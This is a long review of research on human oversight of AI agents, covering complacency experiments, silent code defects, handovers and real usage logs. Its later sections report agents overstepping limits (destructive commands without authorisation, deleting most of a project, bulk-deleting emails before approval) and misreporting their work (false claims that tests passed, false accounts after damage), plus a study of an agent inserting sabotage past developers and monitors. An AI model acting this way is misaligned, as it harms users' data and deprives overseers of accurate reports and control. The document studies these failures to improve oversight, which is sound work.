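An experiment that only shows people checking a reliable agent less can't distinguish complacency from a rational choice, because both predict the same behaviour. A better experiment would also vary how serious errors are and tell reviewers about it. Rational reviewers should check more when errors are more serious, while complacent ones should respond too little. An experiment lasting an afternoon can measure tiredness, but it can't measure the loss of skills over months.

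Some of the disagreement is about values. Experiments can measure how much control an operator had and how much people blame the operator, but not how much blame the operator deserves. They can also estimate how many errors a second reviewer would catch, but the company still has to decide how much damage to other people's data it will risk to save that reviewer's time.

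## Experiments on people checking the work of agents

Experimenters have tested some of these predictions since the early 1990s, first with simulated cockpits and more recently with AI agents. Most give participants automated output with known errors and count how many the participants catch. The results are easy to score, but each task lasts minutes, whereas the database migration lasts three days.

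### Monitoring a machine that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

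After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review gives detection rates of 33% for constant reliability and 82% for variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions, which fits the attention theory of complacency. Some people in the constant condition had a consistently poor routine, so steady performance may make people less vigilant even when it is poor.

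An aid can also make people worse at noticing whatever it misses. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes 80 students who flew a similar simulation and had to respond to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events but failed to announce six. These students missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and the others to 84.

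The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges on the same screen were always right. The students also underestimated the aid, since they thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling people that an agent makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether two people do better than one. The NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone. Both members of a pair had to monitor the screen, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

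If each person missed 31% of events independently, a pair would miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six events. With 96 crews, an improvement that large would have been hard to overlook, but a small one could have gone undetected. Both people looked at the same screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second person would help if they looked at different evidence.

Students required to verify every announcement did not do significantly better than students who could choose whether to verify, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each announcement had no effect. Explaining how people over-rely on such aids helped a little. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Double-checking an instruction on the screen is easier than noticing something nobody has pointed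 out. An agent that has lost the billing rule won't report the loss, so noticing it is the kind of task the training did not help with.

Making someone accountable for checking an agent's work may not improve their checking. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so a company investigating a failed run should not rely on what the overseer recalls seeing.

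### Programmers and silent defects

An October 2026 experiment comes much closer to overseeing a coding agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an agent. Each person received two tasks of each type:

- **No defect:** the agent's code was correct and passed the checks that came with the task.
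- **Silent defect:** the code was wrong but still passed the checks.
- **Visible failure:** the code was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the full requirements at any time.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result (39%). The rate varied greatly between tasks. One of 12 people resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, while nine of 12 resolved one that ignored refunds in a billing calculation. The 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and isn't a general rate at which people catch agents' errors.

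Participants were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve (79%). Asking the engineer "Are you sure?" before the migration goes live would therefore reveal little.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the one they resolved. A manager might learn more by asking whether someone checked a result more carefully than usual. However, the participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may make a check feel more thorough.

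Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed the defect. Part of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defects, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have caught the missed ones with five more minutes of checking.

Participants who rated their programming skill higher resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with resolving more defects. Knowledge of the work may therefore matter more than familiarity with agents when a company chooses an overseer.

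The researchers also recorded participants' gaze, heart rate, breathing and keyboard use to look for signs of careful oversight. Gaze, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish resolved defects from missed ones, but time without typing did. Participants spent 62% of the task not typing when they resolved a defect and 43% when they missed one, perhaps because people stop typing to read and think. An employer that measured reviewers by their activity could end up penalising the careful ones.

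### Where the checks fell short

Few of the failures came from people who did no checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the compulsory checks. The researchers traced what happened in each case:

| What the participant did | Number of silent defects |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
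| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures came from checks that could not have exposed the problem. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example would not test refunds. A useful test would enter a charge and an equal refund, then check that the total is zero. In another task, a participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike. They tested this themselves, and the code failed.

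Some participants asked the agent to write the tests or check its own work. This can help if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, the agent decides what might be wrong, which was the part of the work that most needed a person.

A company that wants a useful record of a review should therefore ask what result would have revealed an error. For example, "Compared every row with the first morning's copy and found no differences" is more useful than "Checked the billing tables", which could mean almost anything, because it describes a test that would have failed if an agent had changed a row.

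Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first three solutions were correct. They made extra checks in almost the same share of cases in both rounds, but in the second round more of those checks targeted the actual requirements. Everyone saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice.

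### After a visible failure

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. In interviews the same researchers held before the experiment, one AI user said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. This could mean that a single success is enough to restore people's trust.

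The evidence for this is thin. Only six people contributed to the second figure. Overall, participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. If extra alertness had only worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly 39% instead of dropping to 9%. Some of the drop is probably due to chance or harder tasks, although a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

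Defects were also unusually common, since two-thirds of the tasks contained one. People who supervise a good agent will see far fewer failures, and may go days without a reminder that the agent can fail.

### A clearer display of the agent's work

One possible remedy is to make an agent's work easier to inspect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

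In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

Some participants trusted the agent's account over what the page showed. One had asked for extra items with a pizza, read in the log that the cart held three items, and believed this even though the browser showed two. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

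Participants also changed their standards as they went. One asked for all the recipes that met a description, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that was good enough. A reviewer who knew only the original request would have marked that result as a failure. Anyone who takes over the checking therefore needs to know which departures from the request the user has already accepted.

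The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants rejected 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart that shows only the plan hides the error.

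In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report:

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
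| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants who found an error found it faster with the new display, but participants overall accepted as many wrong answers as before. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants also felt more confident when they accepted wrong answers. With only 12 participants, all these estimates are uncertain, and the experiment could have missed a worthwhile gain in accuracy.

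The added confidence may come from how the researchers built the display. They wrote its contents by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Any judge that reads only the agent's record has the same weakness, but a tick also looks like independent confirmation.

### Supervising several agents at once

People who supervise several agents at once also have to work out which one needs help. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) tested a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, logs each agent's work and shows every agent's status on a dashboard. Sixteen developers worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six pieces of work and a 20-minute limit.

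With the tool, developers completed an average of 5.69 of the six tasks, compared with 4.19 without it, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. At their busiest, they ran 3.25 agents at once, compared with 2.31 without the tool. They also rated their own ability to notice when an agent had finished or needed them at an average of 6.2 out of seven, up from 3.6.

The developers' sense of control rose only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.3 out of seven, and their rating of how well they had redirected the agents rose from 3.9 to 4.1. Either change could be due to chance. One of the two developers who did not prefer the tool worried about giving up control and reported "not thinking as hard".

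The experiment also did not measure how many errors the developers caught, because they did not have to review the code. The researchers used only a light check to confirm that each completed piece of work corresponded to a real change, so some of the additional work could have contained undetected defects. A dashboard like this is most useful when an agent stops and waits for an answer, but an agent that has forgotten the billing rule keeps working, and its status looks normal.

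Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into their code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. An agent that hides sabotage behind a plausible explanation is probably harder to catch than one that makes an honest mistake, so the 94% figure is a poor guide to how often people miss ordinary drift.

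Reviewers' response to warnings is more worrying, because most plans for detecting drift assume that someone will act on an alert. The hypothetical detector described earlier caught 18 of 20 drifting runs. If reviewers dismissed 56% of its real alerts, the company would correct only about eight of the 20. Improving the detector would help little unless reviewers dismissed fewer real alerts.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

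Doctors are a useful comparison because they are trained to make the same judgements as the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and, for each one, saw a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

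| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The planted errors were far more common than errors should be in a good product, and the radiologists could not run a test to check the suggestion. In that respect they were more like the bank reviewer who must decide whether an agent treated a client fairly than an engineer who can query a database.

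*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered their accuracy to well below its level without AI.

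Inexperienced people may therefore gain the most from an AI's correct output and lose the most from its mistakes. If a company assigns junior staff to check agents because the agents do the difficult work, it could be giving the job to the people most likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Handing a run to another overseer

A colleague who takes over the migration when the engineer goes home depends on what the engineer passes on. None of these experiments tested such a handover. The nearest good evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of each shift.

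Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine children's hospitals before and after they introduced a method called I-PASS. The name stands for the five parts of a handover, which translate fairly easily to an agent's run:

| Part of the handover | For a patient | For the migration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Whether the run is going well or needs close attention |
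| Patient summary | The history and the treatment plan | The current design, the finished work and any changes the engineer has accepted |
| Action list | What to do and when | Compare the billing tables with the first morning's copy at midnight |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | If an agent changes any table the billing team owns, stop the run |
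| Synthesis by the receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The colleague repeats the rules and says when they would stop the run |

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable injuries from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3 (30%). Non-preventable injuries hardly changed, as one would expect if better communication was responsible. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the change.

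This is stronger evidence than most of the experiments on agents, because it measured harm to real patients during ordinary work. But the hospitals introduced training, observation of handovers and a publicity campaign along with the five-part method, so the study can't isolate the method's effect. It also compared each hospital with its own past, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall in errors. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

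The evidence from medical handovers applies best to information that one overseer has and the next one needs. The colleague who has never heard of the billing rule lacks such information, and repeating the rules aloud would quickly reveal the gap. The evidence applies less well to errors that neither person knows about. A doctor can also examine the patient after a poor handover, whereas the colleague may face thousands of lines of log. Given these differences, there is no reason to expect the same 23% reduction.

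### What the countermeasures achieve

*Planted errors* are clearly useful for measuring reviewers' performance, but none of these studies compared reviewers who regularly received them with reviewers who did not. The best hint that they improve performance is that Dissanayake's programmers did better after seeing their results. This suggests promptly showing reviewers what they missed and which test would have found it. If alertness does fade after one correct task, occasional planted errors won't sustain it.

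A few planted errors can only roughly measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. This is enough to show that the reviewer misses a lot, but not enough to rank employees.

Some evidence for *forced pauses* comes from a different setting, in which people received advice from an AI. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before they used the advice, for example by making them wait for it or decide for themselves first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants also liked them least, so users might turn them off if they can.

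The word "Verify" in the cockpit experiments had no effect, perhaps because people could ignore it and continue. A pause probably has to require some thought to work. For instance, the engineer could write down how many customer records the new database should contain before seeing the agent's report. Someone who has to do this hundreds of times a day will soon start to guess, so these pauses are best kept for a few important decisions.

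*Stated assumptions* saved time in the browsing study but did not reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted. They can still reveal choices the user didn't know the agent was making. If the agent listed "customer_accounts is not a billing table" as an assumption, the colleague could question it. But an agent can list only the assumptions it recognises, and it may treat this one as a fact. A display should also show green ticks only for requirements that something other than the agent has verified.

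*Rotation* is the least tested of the four. None of these studies measured whether replacing an overseer partway through a run improves detection. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, but changing overseers that often over three days would require 215 handovers, and a rule could be lost at each one. Participants detected failures well when they had nothing else to do, so it may be more practical to have someone check the run at set times with no other work in front of them.

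### Minutes instead of days

The largest gap in this evidence is that no experiment here followed an overseer through a night, a weekend or a second day. Participants in the browsing study had about five minutes per answer, the programmers typically spent six to 11 minutes on a silent-defect task, and the developers with several agents had 20 minutes per project. Even the 1993 participants spent only two hours in total at the controls.

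It is hard to say whether the results are too pessimistic or too optimistic about real work. Participants were probably more watchful because they knew that researchers were studying them and because they encountered errors far more often than users of a good agent would. But they also had little to lose. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked serious work more carefully.

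A longer task also changes what the overseer has to notice. The programmers could reopen a complete and correct list of requirements at any time. In the migration, the requirements are spread across a chat, a file and a meeting, and some of them change. An overseer on the third day has to remember a rule from the first, know whether it still applies, and realise that the agent no longer has it. None of these experiments tested this situation, in which drift is most likely to go unnoticed.

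An experiment could test this directly by having teams supervise a three-day run alongside their normal work. On the second day, the researchers would secretly remove one rule from the agents' context and measure how many hours passed before someone noticed. Half of the teams could use a structured handover between shifts, and the other half their usual one. This would be expensive, because each team would provide only one main result for three days of work.

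## Session logs, usage data and incidents from real use

Unlike the experiments, records of ordinary use involve people with real work at stake. But nobody planted the errors in these records, so researchers have no answer key to score people against. They can count complaints, interruptions and reported accidents, but these counts leave out problems nobody noticed.

### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed logs of 20,574 coding sessions that developers had chosen to make public. The sessions came from 1,639 projects and were recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers cut the middle out of long stretches of agent output but kept every user message in full. A language model then examined each session as a whole and listed the points where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass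 removed almost half of these because the log didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes of "misalignment". Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93%.

The sessions came from two kinds of tool. In a code editor, developers usually work alongside the agent, while command-line tools such as Claude Code tend to get larger jobs. An episode can involve more than one problem, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

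| What the developer objected to | All episodes | Code editors | Command-line tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| It misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
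| It went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| It ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Agents broke constraints in ways that ranged from slightly annoying to seriously risky. Some kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. One was asked only to allow empty values in a single database column and turned the change into a full migration. Others ran destructive commands without authorisation.

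Misreporting usually meant announcing success too early, for example by claiming that tests had passed or that an upload had worked. In 28% of these episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint, typically by falsely reporting that it had met one of the developer's conditions. An overseer who checks compliance by reading the agent's final report would miss these cases.

The researchers attributed only 4.3% of episodes to lost context and 36.5% to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. The low figure for lost context is weak evidence that compaction matters little in practice. The median session had only three to five messages from the user, depending on the tool, so many sessions were probably too short for compaction. Logs also don't normally show whether an instruction was still in the context window when the agent broke it, and the model's labels for causes matched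 the experts' only 72% of the time. The figures do support the conclusion that agents often break rules they have recently been given, which reloading an instruction file won't fix.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's lost time and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, such as by finalising a release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work. Damage caused by command-line agents more often reached beyond the code, to things like a live website or an outside service.

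Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. The outcome of the other 90.7% is unknown, because people complain about failures more readily than they confirm fixes. In 91.5% of the visible resolutions, the developer explicitly corrected the agent; in 5.5%, the developer took over; and in 3%, the agent corrected itself.

That 3% is a poor measure of how often agents fix their own mistakes, because the study includes an episode only if the developer objected. An agent that repaired an error before anyone complained would not normally appear. The 91.5% shows that once developers have seen a problem, they usually have to drive the correction.

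### How the pattern changed

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes. A category's share can grow even when its number of episodes falls. For example, if 30 of 100 episodes involve broken constraints one month and 24 of 60 do a year later, the share rises from 30% to 40%.

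The rise in broken constraints is the better supported of the two trends, because it was statistically significant in both kinds of tool. The rise in inaccurate self-reports was not significant in either kind on its own. Part of it may come from a shift over the period toward command-line sessions, which have more inaccurate self-reports. These sessions also have fewer episodes per user message (0.05, against 0.13 in editors), so the shift may explain some of the overall fall in that rate too.

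Problems also tended to recur. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same project also had an episode 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Some projects are probably harder, and some developers complain more. Another possible reason is that a correction typed into the chat disappears when the session ends, unless someone moves it to the instruction file.

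### Drift that nobody objected to

This study records drift only when an agent departs from its instructions, the developer notices, and the developer says so in the chat. Suppose agents depart from their instructions 100 times in a month, and developers notice 40 cases, complain about 30 and fix the other ten without comment. The researchers can count only the 30 complaints. If agents depart from their instructions just as often the next month, but developers watch less closely and complain about only 15 cases, the recorded rate halves.

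The fall in episodes could therefore reflect better agents, less attentive developers or both. Better agents are the more natural explanation because models improved so much over the period, but these logs can't confirm it. In the laboratory, programmers resolved only 39% of silent defects, so the episodes missing from the count could easily outnumber those in it.

The blind spot also distorts the ranking in the table. Developers tend to complain when an agent ignores a direct order, but they may fix a small coding error by hand without mentioning it. The case of the biologists' agent, which used one fly to represent a whole group, would not have been recorded if nobody had looked beyond its answer. The growing share of inaccurate self-reports could be partly due to developers learning to check what agents claim.

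Baumann and colleagues' earlier analysis of command-line sessions, which Tang and colleagues cite, found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. People discard code for many reasons, but this suggests that a lot of correction happens outside the chat. The analysis also found that users pushed back in 41% of turns, far more than the roughly five episodes per 100 user messages that Tang and colleagues counted in command-line sessions. The rate depends heavily on how pushback is defined, and the two results may be compatible because one episode can span several messages and Tang and colleagues applied a strict filter.

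To estimate what users miss, researchers would need to compare the finished work with the original instructions in a random sample of sessions, including those without complaints. This would take far more expert time than reading the chat.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

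Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users' supervision is better targeted. But they may instead have become complacent, with interruptions that don't catch the errors that matter.

The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest form of complacency, in which people stop paying attention. But many interruptions are unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic's model classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help, and 7% because the user wanted to do the next step personally. Anthropic doesn't break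 these reasons down by how experienced the users were, so the extra interruptions could be mostly corrections or mostly impatience.

Interruptions may also replace refusals. Suppose that over 100 turns, a new user refuses eight approval requests and interrupts five times, making 13 corrections. Over the same number of turns, an experienced user with automatic approval has no requests to refuse and interrupts nine times. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but makes four fewer corrections. Anthropic reports no refusal rates, so we can't tell from its published data whether this happens.

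More ordinary explanations are also possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users were partly just keeping the default. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

The following measurements would help separate the two readings:

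| Measurement | Better-targeted supervision | Complacency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of errors that users catch, from an expert audit of randomly chosen sessions | Steady or rising with experience | Falling with experience |
| Time between the agent's first mistake and the interruption | Short, especially for serious mistakes | Long, or no interruption at all |
| Where users interrupt or restore approval | Mostly around risky actions | Mostly when the agent is slow |
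| Use of automatic approval after a switch to an unfamiliar project | Drops for a while | Stays the same |

The first of these matters most, and the comparison would have to use tasks of similar difficulty. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff can't read the underlying sessions, so such an audit would need consenting users. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that experienced users still supervise their agents and that how well they do so is unknown.

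The data are also weak evidence about runs lasting days. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only about one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than around 45 minutes. Most of these users were probably at their desks, and someone who interrupts 9% of turns during the day may not interrupt any overnight.

Human oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The true figures may be lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled calls with no human involvement as having some. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

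Agents can partly compensate by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent can tell that something is unclear, but an agent that had lost the billing rule in the database migration would see no reason to ask.

### What counts as an intervention

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how its own researchers use agents, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, so the agent may have taken much less or more time. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

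The post doesn't define "intervention". It presents the figure as evidence that agents need human steering, so an intervention is presumably any input from a researcher that redirects the agent or gets it moving again after the task has begun. In the migration, that could mean any of these:

- The engineer tells the agent to stop changing a billing table.
- The engineer answers a question about the new design.
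- The engineer supplies a missing password.
- The engineer changes the design after a meeting.

Only the first of these corrects drift. The second and third may show that the original instructions were incomplete, and the fourth that the plan changed. A figure that combines them shows that people were still needed, but not for which of these reasons.

The figure also covers only successful tasks. Some failed tasks may have had no intervention because the researcher didn't notice the problem, and others may have had several that didn't help. So the figure can't show how often an intervention keeps a task from failing.

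The terms in these three sources are easy to confuse, but they refer to different events:

| Source | Event | What the count leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | The developer objects in the chat | Errors nobody noticed, and errors the developer fixed silently |
| Anthropic | The user stops the agent while it is working | Refused approvals, and corrections after the agent has stopped |
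| OpenAI | Human steering during a task, with no published definition | Failed tasks, and errors nobody noticed |

Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Anthropic's model judged whether tasks succeeded, so an error that both the employee and the model missed would have made the figures look better.

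The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses a different measure, the share of all tasks that agents completed successfully without help. Between March and October, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its method and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over to agents.

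In October, 65% of the longer tasks either failed or needed help, but the published figures don't separate the failures from the successes that needed help. If agents succeeded on 70% of these tasks overall, half of the successes needed help, but if they succeeded on 40%, only one in eight did. The September figure can't be used to work out the split, because it covers an earlier period and uses an older method.

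Agents' need for help varied a lot with the type of work. From August to October, they succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates between these for other work, including 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. A single rule for how closely to supervise agents would therefore be too strict for some of this work and too loose for the rest.

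Researchers also have less time for each agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the average OpenAI researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Two-thirds ran four or more agents at once at their busiest, counting subagents. A researcher who spent eight hours only watching agents could give each hour of agent work about ten and a half minutes of attention. Researchers have other work to do, so the actual figure must be far lower, and they have to choose what to look at.

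### Approval fatigue

Approval requests take up the same limited attention. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

In 105 of the reports, a failure of user review contributed to the incident. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting some users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the agent's request for approval didn't give the user enough information to judge it. Some reports fall into both groups.

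The two problems make each other worse. A session can produce hundreds of approval requests, and each one normally shows the agent's proposed command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Reading such requests carefully takes effort and reveals almost nothing, so people learn to approve them without looking, choose "don't ask again", or turn the requests off.

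When a command fails because the sandbox blocks a file it needs, many harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox. After enough of these offers, some users disable the sandbox altogether.

Approving an agent's requests can take a lot of attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. As a rough estimate, one request every two minutes would add up to 600 a week, and reading each for 20 seconds would take three hours and 20 minutes. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the user would see one about every 12 days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones in a row. People in the monitoring experiments missed the most failures under these conditions.

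Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning the protection off may have been sensible at the time, but nobody turned it back on after the cleanup.

Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval to decision fatigue, but they counted settings and outcomes and didn't measure fatigue. Some users may simply have decided that the time saved was worth the risk. The reports also can't show how much automatic approval raises that risk. It played a part in 28% of them, and Anthropic found it in 20 to 40% of Claude Code sessions, depending on the user's experience. The two populations differ too much to compare properly, but the figures don't suggest that automatic approval is greatly overrepresented among accidents.

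Public reports are also a skewed sample because people can't report harm they never notice. This inflates the share of users who noticed the harm immediately, which was 83% where the user's awareness was known. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and another 11% gave a false account. About 40% of the losses with a known outcome were at least partly permanent.

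Asking users fewer and better questions can reduce fatigue. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area, so the user can review their combined effect at the end instead of approving each command. It still requires approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because a leaked password can't be undone. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes in the other three for the user to decide on. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

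This approach still relies on someone recognising a bad change at the final review, and a three-day run could produce a long list of changes. It also covers only files on the user's machine, so it could not recall an email or restore a table in a remote database. Two of the best-known accidents involved losses of these kinds.

### An inbox in February 2026

Instructions disappeared during compaction in 28 of the 290 reports, and in 38 the agent ignored instructions. The best-known account of a lost instruction comes from Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory. In posts on X in February 2026, Yue described asking an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to delete or archive, and to wait for approval before acting. The agent began deleting emails in bulk without waiting.

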